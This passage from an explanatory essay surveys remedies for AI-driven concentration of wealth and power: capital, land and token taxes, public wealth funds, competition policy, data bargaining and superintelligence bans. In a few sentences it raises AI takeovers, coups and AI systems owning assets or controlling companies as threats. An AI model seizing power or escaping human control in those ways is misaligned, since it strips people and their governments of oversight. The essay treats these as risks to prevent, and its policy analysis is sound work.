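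Whether a planner could run an economy well is a separate question. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might overcome the limits on calculation that have long been an argument against central planning. Goldstein and Salib answer that a planner would also need knowledge, much of which people can't put into words and reveal only when they have to choose between real goods at real prices. They add that where markets work properly, even a perfect planner couldn't make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. That still leaves plenty for a planner to do, since markets don't work properly for pollution or excessive automation.

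The greater danger is that nobody could get rid of a bad planner. Goldstein and Salib note that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's influential argument about how AI could lock in one set of values forever assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, but a world planner would be one. In a democracy, voters can remove a government when they see things going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Under a world planner, people might have no vote, no rival state to flee to and no foreign army to threaten or rescue them. Ending competition would therefore remove one cause of disempowerment but make any disempowerment that did happen much more likely to last.

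### China

China isn't a pure example of any of these systems. The state owns the largest banks and the main energy and telecommunications companies, while private companies make many of the country's best-known products, including AI models. The Communist Party has authority over all of these companies.

The pressure to automate is at least as strong in China as in the United States. Chinese factories install more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. Companies compete so fiercely on price that the national government has campaigned against it, although local governments often keep struggling local companies alive. State ownership hasn't reliably protected jobs. State-owned companies laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the government wanted them to become profitable.

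Chinese households consume about 40% of GDP, compared with around 70% in the United States, partly because families save a lot and partly because banks and governments direct so much money into investment. This looks rather like the reinvestment that Pueyo describes, except that officials make many of the decisions that companies make in Pueyo's account. Founders of private companies have also become billionaires, so limiting owners' political freedom hasn't prevented great fortunes.

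Those fortunes don't give their owners control of the government. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share offering in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. An American president would find it much harder to do that. China therefore has some protection against the form of claim A in which capitalists buy the state, but its people have little against the state itself. They can't vote the Party out or form independent unions, and in 2018 the Party abolished the limit on presidential terms.

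Chinese leaders still have reasons to care what people think. They abandoned their strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, although the spread of the virus and the economic damage also contributed. Fear of unrest could make them slow down layoffs, and they have more power than most governments to order companies to do so. But they fear unrest partly because they need police and soldiers, who might refuse to act, and need people to go back to work afterwards, and automation would reduce both needs.

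Armies are the clearest comparison because they have no shareholders. In a 2019 policy paper, the Chinese government said that warfare was moving towards the use of AI. In 2023, the American defence department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The department said it needed them to offset China's advantage in numbers.

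## What could prevent it?

Abolishing private ownership wouldn't remove the danger, because officials could gain the power that owners would otherwise have, and rival states would still compete. Most of the proposed remedies keep markets and try to change who gets the gains from AI, who controls it, or how quickly it arrives. A remedy is more useful if it spreads power as well as income, if it still works when owners can move their capital abroad, and if people can win it while employers and governments still need their work.

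### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel, who expect automation to concentrate nearly all wealth, want a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. A tax on what the rich spend might eventually raise about as much, since people invest money in order to spend it later. But until then, the rich would keep their whole fortunes and the power that comes with them. Redistributing capital itself would give other people part of that power. Trammell and Patel think spreading power in this way is probably the main reason to keep private property at all in an automated economy. Otherwise the state might as well own everything, let AI entrepreneurs compete to run it, and share out the proceeds.

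The tax would slow growth much more than it would today. At present, rich countries grow mainly because technology makes workers more productive. If people save less, the country ends up somewhat poorer than it would have been, but it eventually grows as fast as before. Once machines can build and run other machines, growth depends directly on how much owners reinvest:

g = s × r

Here g is the growth rate, s is the fraction of capital income reinvested, and r is the return on capital. Suppose the return is 20% and owners reinvest 80% of their income, so the economy grows by 16% a year. If a tax takes a quarter of capital income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth drops to 12%. After 20 years, the economy is half the size it would have been without the tax. In a standard model of today's economy, where capital gets a third of income, cutting investment by a quarter would eventually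 leave output only about 13% lower.

Even with this loss, the taxed economy in this example ends up nearly ten times as large as when it started. The loss would be smaller if the people who received the money reinvested some of it. If they reinvested 80%, as the owners do, growth would stay at 16%. Trammell and Patel expect some loss even then, because large fortunes tend to earn higher returns than small ones.

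They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. But the tax would raise little from people who lived for centuries. They also suggest making rich individuals spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. That would stop the most determined savers' fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's, but a billionaire could meet the requirement by buying newspapers and political advertisements.

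### Could owners move their capital out of reach?

Owners can avoid a high tax by building their next factory in another country, even though few can move an existing one. At a 100% return, as in the earlier example, an investor who sends all new investment to the country with the lower tax can have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country within a year. At a 5% return, the same shift takes around a decade. Fast depreciation makes leaving even easier. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, so an owner who stopped replacing them would have less than half their value left in the high-tax country after two years.

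Full automation would also remove companies' main reason to stay where they are, which is the need to be near skilled workers. A robot factory could operate in an empty desert, in international waters or eventually in space.

Large countries can currently put pressure on tax havens because the havens have small populations and therefore small economies. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on American payments to banks that hid American customers. In an automated world, a haven's economy could grow without a larger population. If a haven started with 5% of the world's capital and its capital grew by 40% a year while capital everywhere else grew by 20%, it would have more than the rest of the world combined after about 19 years, and could then threaten the countries that had hoped to punish it.

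So a capital tax needs an international agreement, and governments could enforce one most easily now, while tax havens are still weak. Trammell and Patel offer only the "tenuous hope" that AI will help countries watch one another and keep their promises.

Land can't be moved out of a country, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But a government can't collect more than the land earns, because then nobody would want to own it. Natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, so even a 100% tax on them would raise a smaller share of income than the American federal government alone collects, which is about 17% of the country's GDP. City land earns more, but largely because people and businesses want to be near each other, which would matter less if production could go anywhere.

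A land tax would still have a great advantage for Marta, whose fixed payment eventually failed to cover the land and energy she needed. If the government paid her out of a tax on both, her payment would rise with their price. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to grow towards 100% if machines eventually fill the world, so the tax would raise the most in the situation most dangerous for her.

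### Taxing the use of AI

Governments could also tax AI where people use it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. If a customer in Greece bought $1 worth of tokens and the rate was 10%, the AI company would owe the Greek government 10 cents. Moving its data centre to a tax haven would not reduce the tax, and countries with no AI companies would get some revenue.

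The tax might have to be very high to replace what governments lose. In the earlier example, American pay fell by $6 trillion and the federal government lost $1.65 trillion in taxes on work. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the cost, companies would spend $600 billion on it, and a 10% tax would raise $60 billion, less than 4% of the loss. Replacing all of it would take a rate of 275%. Even with that tax, AI would cost only about 38% of the workers' old pay, so companies would still automate, but they would have a strong reason to evade the tax.

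Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the token counts. If a count looked wrong, the government could charge a standard amount for that type of model, as Norway does with oil companies that might misreport their prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. For now, every serious check would need such an inspection, because researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems in either of the first two steps. A company could also avoid the tax by downloading a model and running it on its own computers. Governments might need an international register of advanced chips to catch companies that do this.

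A bigger problem is that the proposal exempts AI that one business sells to another. This follows the usual economic advice to tax final consumption, because taxing each step of production distorts how companies work. But the exemption would also cover the insurer that replaced 2,000 claims handlers. The paper presents robot taxes as a way to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers, and a token tax with this exemption would leave most of that advantage in place.

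Powerful countries might block the tax too. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group such as the European Union could resist that pressure better than one country could. They want governments to pass the law early but start charging the tax only when AI profits become very large. That would help with timing, but people would still depend on the state to share the money.

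### Public funds and personal stakes

A public wealth fund gives a population a share of capital. Alaska has saved some of its oil income in one since the 1970s and has paid residents a dividend from it since 1982. Norway puts its oil fund's returns into the government budget. The Norwegian fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians keep their stake if companies move factories from one country to another. Any tax on companies within one country's borders is more vulnerable to capital moving away.

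Countries without oil would have to get the shares some other way. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business so that the tax covered only the AI part. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay every American $1,000 a year.

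Those payments would cost about $340 billion a year. That is nearly all the fund could spend, since it is limited to 5% of its value, and it would leave little for the schools, health care and housing that the bill also mentions. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Large American companies usually pay out between 1 and 2% of their market value. At 1.5%, the fund would collect $105 billion, or about $310 a person. Roll Call reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

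Unlike most redistribution plans, the bill directly addresses control of AI companies. According to a Congressional Research Service analysis described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the government would get voting rights and board seats. The voting rights matter at a company like Anthropic, where half of the ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the vote unless the law overrode the founders' special share. Sanders wants the fund's seven commissioners to be able to block decisions that would put many people out of work.

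The president would appoint those commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, so the new power would belong to whoever won elections. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this objection in its title. Research on oil strengthens the objection, because Ross and Andersen found that oil harmed democracy after governments took the profits for themselves, and a fund this large would give the American government its own income from AI.

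*Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that a government that owned stakes in AI companies would have a reason to keep them from failing. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but the government could still help the companies with contracts or weak regulation. If half of every AI company's profit went to the public, voters might also become less willing to support rules that reduced it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may welcome public stakes partly as insurance against regulation.

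The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. If it passed, companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer in court. But the general idea of giving the public a share of AI wealth has unusually wide support. President Trump has talked about giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested giving everyone a capital account.

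Personal accounts could avoid some of the danger of a government fund. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government deciding to pay them each year.

People who spent all the interest would fall behind, however. Suppose each person gets £20,000, which earns 10% a year, in an economy that grows by 8%. Someone who spends the full £2,000 each year will still have £20,000 after 27 years, but the economy will be eight times as large, so their share will be an eighth of what it was. To keep up, they could spend only £400 in the first year. The scheme would therefore need either larger accounts or regular additions, and the additions would depend on politics again.

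Even so, a government would probably find it harder to take away property people already held than to reduce a yearly payment. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half to help with a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Property, like the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, is worth more than a promise of future payments because it lasts.

### Breaking up companies and bargaining over data

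Carvalho calls competition policy "a critical tool", because a few AI companies could otherwise control much of the world's mental work and deny it to firms or countries they disliked. Governments could use existing laws to block mergers, break up dominant companies, or stop cloud companies from favouring their own AI models. Even a foreign company has to obey these laws to sell in a large market.

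But Carvalho's other two dangers, the collapse of democratic institutions and the loss of human skills, don't depend on a monopoly. Elites could stop needing ordinary people even if hundreds of companies sold cheap AI, and the low prices would speed up automation. Competition policy could keep one company from ruling everybody else, but it wouldn't give power to people who own nothing.

Collective bargaining might give power to some of the people who produce the information that AI companies use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, scientists, artists and others negotiate together over that information. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can collect and process huge amounts of it.

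Suppose an AI company earns an extra £100 million from the archives of 1,000 local newspapers. It would lose only £5,000 if any one of them refused, because the others cover similar events. Newspapers bargaining separately could therefore get at most £5 million in total. If they all refused, the company would lose the whole £100 million, so by bargaining together they could ask for much more. They could also demand limits on what the company did with their work, which would give them some power as well as money.

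Vincent and colleagues doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, because AI companies have so much political influence and countries find it hard to coordinate. But their own plan also needs help from governments. Competition law might restrain AI companies, but it usually treats rival sellers who agree on a price as a cartel, so regulators would have to make an exception to let the companies' suppliers organise.

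This kind of leverage may not last much longer than a worker's. Companies have already trained models on much of what people have written, and increasingly use practice problems to improve them. A foreign developer might also ignore the agreement and use the archives. The insurance company's former claims handlers would get little from this leverage unless they had kept control of the records of their work.

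### Giving everyone their own AI

Drago and Laine want to change which technology people build. They would first reduce the risk of disasters, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to rewrite insecure software. These measures would be useful anyway, but they also think that without them a frightened public might let a government or a single project take control of all advanced AI.

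They would then spread AI widely. In the short term, developers would build tools that make people more productive, such as programming software that a person directs, rather than agents that replace the programmer. Later, everyone would have AI tailored to their own knowledge and judgement. A roofer's AI, for example, might know which slates had lasted on local houses and sell that knowledge to builders. The roofer would keep the income, and the state would tax the roofer rather than the software.

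Drago and Laine accept that making people more productive is a temporary solution. In April 2025, they expected it to last at least a few years, partly because the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If that pace continues, AI will reach any given task length in roughly half the time the older trend implied.

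Davidson's argument that copying would push AI wages down towards the cost of computing weakens the case for the long-term plan, because it also applies to a system that works for a roofer. The roofer would make money only while the local knowledge stayed scarce, and a company that sent drones over every roof in the country could soon have better information. Most people would also need to own some of the chips, land or companies, so the plan depends on other ways of spreading capital.

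Drago and Laine also want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. Hardly anybody would lose from such a ban now, and it would block the most direct way for claim B to come true. But it wouldn't stop a human director from signing whatever the software recommended, and it wouldn't make ownership among humans any more equal. Countries without the ban might also attract AI-run companies.

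Their third aim is to make institutions more democratic. For example, an AI system could give politicians a detailed account of what voters wanted, and AI auditors could check confidential records without revealing them. These tools could make it easier for a willing government to listen to its citizens, but an unwilling one could use the same detailed knowledge to control them.

### Limiting development

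People would keep their leverage for longer if nobody built AI that could replace them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go further than any of the taxes. It would forbid systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

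The bill hasn't become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump, who has resisted stricter oversight, could veto it. Casar already seems to be seeking a narrower ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November he called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

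A ban on general AI systems wouldn't necessarily save jobs. Companies could build hundreds of narrow systems, such as one for insurance claims and another for bookkeeping, that together replace a large part of the workforce. But this would probably take longer than using one general system, and some jobs would be hard to automate this way, so people would have more time to win a share of the gains.

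Developers could also move abroad, and a ban in one country alone might only change which country built superintelligence first. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. That might work as long as the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers.

Drago and Laine oppose pauses because they think whoever enforced one would gain too much power. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a worldwide body that could decide which models anyone may train, and concedes that centralising AI might make takeovers worse. A body that controls the only advanced AI seems more dangerous than one that stops everyone from building it. The new American department would also answer to courts and Congress. But it would have to inspect the most capable systems, and a future president might prefer to use those systems.

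### Would it be better to wait?

Davidson thinks much of this work can wait, because he expects people to be able to handle a gradual problem as it appears. He considers AI takeovers and coups more urgent, since people may discover them too late to stop them. He also points out that people will have a very strong reason to act if everyone is losing power.

Acting early has risks. American data can't yet show how much of labour's lost income is due to AI, and a tax designed for the wrong problem could slow useful technology without any benefit. It is also hard to write good rules for a technology before knowing how it will develop.

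But Davidson's point about motives applies only if everyone is losing. He thinks it much more likely that some people would stay in power. His case for waiting is weakest in that outcome, because those people would have good reason to delay any remedy that took their wealth away and could spend heavily on politicians who agreed with them.

Governments might also lose the ability to respond. Subramanyam Sahoo argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that officials pay attention to visible crises and neglect slow ones. For example, a finance ministry with 20 economists working on how to tax an automated economy might move 15 of them to emergency work whenever a large employer closes or a bank fails. After a few years of this, the best economists might have left, the ministry might rely on AI for its forecasts, and nobody there could design the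 tax even if ministers asked for it.

In Sahoo's simulation of this process, it takes 15 to 20 years for governments to lose the capacity to recover, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. These figures come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from observing any government, so they are no guide to how much time there is. They also don't rule out that a crisis would help. The American income tax and the break-up of Standard Oil both followed decades of visible abuse, and a sudden wave of layoffs might finally get a capital tax passed.

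Sahoo's remedies are deliberately inefficient. Long-term planning would have a budget that politicians couldn't raid during an emergency, and people would have to make certain important decisions without AI recommendations, much as an airline might make pilots land by hand sometimes so that they don't forget how.

Waiting improves people's knowledge of which policy to choose but may reduce their power to get it passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government acting now has a 50% chance of choosing a good policy and a 60% chance of passing it, or a 30% chance of success overall. If it waits ten years, its chance of choosing well might rise to 80%, but if its chance of passing the policy fell to 30%, its overall chance would drop to 24%. If the chance of passing it fell only to 40%, the overall chance would be 32%, and waiting would be the better choice. So the decision depends on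 how fast people lose power, which nobody knows.

Governments could pass a tax now that would start only if labour's share of business income fell below some level, say 45%, and leave the exact rate for later. Owners who doubted that the share would ever fall that far would have less reason to oppose the tax. A later government could repeal it, though, so it would be safer to give people company shares early, before the shares became much more valuable and while a strike could still shut down the companies.

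| Remedy | Does it spread power as well as income? | Does it work if capital can move abroad? | Can people win it while they have leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Yes, if people receive capital and not just payments | Poorly, without a worldwide agreement | Possible in one country; a worldwide agreement is much harder |
| Land and resource tax | Mostly income | Yes, but it raises little at first | Yes |
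| Token tax | Income only | Partly; companies can run their own models | Yes, with a later starting date |
| Public wealth fund | Yes, but mainly to whoever controls the government | Yes, if it owns shares worldwide | Yes; the American bill hasn't passed |
| Personal investment accounts | Yes, if the accounts are large and include votes | Yes, if they hold shares worldwide | Yes, and shares are cheaper to provide early |
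| Competition policy | Spreads power among owners | Partly, through access to large markets | Yes; the laws already exist |
| Bargaining over data | Yes, for people whose data companies still need | Poorly, if foreign developers ignore it | Only soon |
| AI for individuals | For a while; later only if people also own capital | Partly; anyone can use a downloaded model | Yes, but perhaps for only a few years |
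| Ban on AI owning assets | Keeps ownership human but not equal | Only if other countries agree | Yes; few people would lose by it now |
| Ban on superintelligence | Preserves existing leverage but doesn't spread wealth | Only with international agreement | Possible, but the American bill faces long odds |
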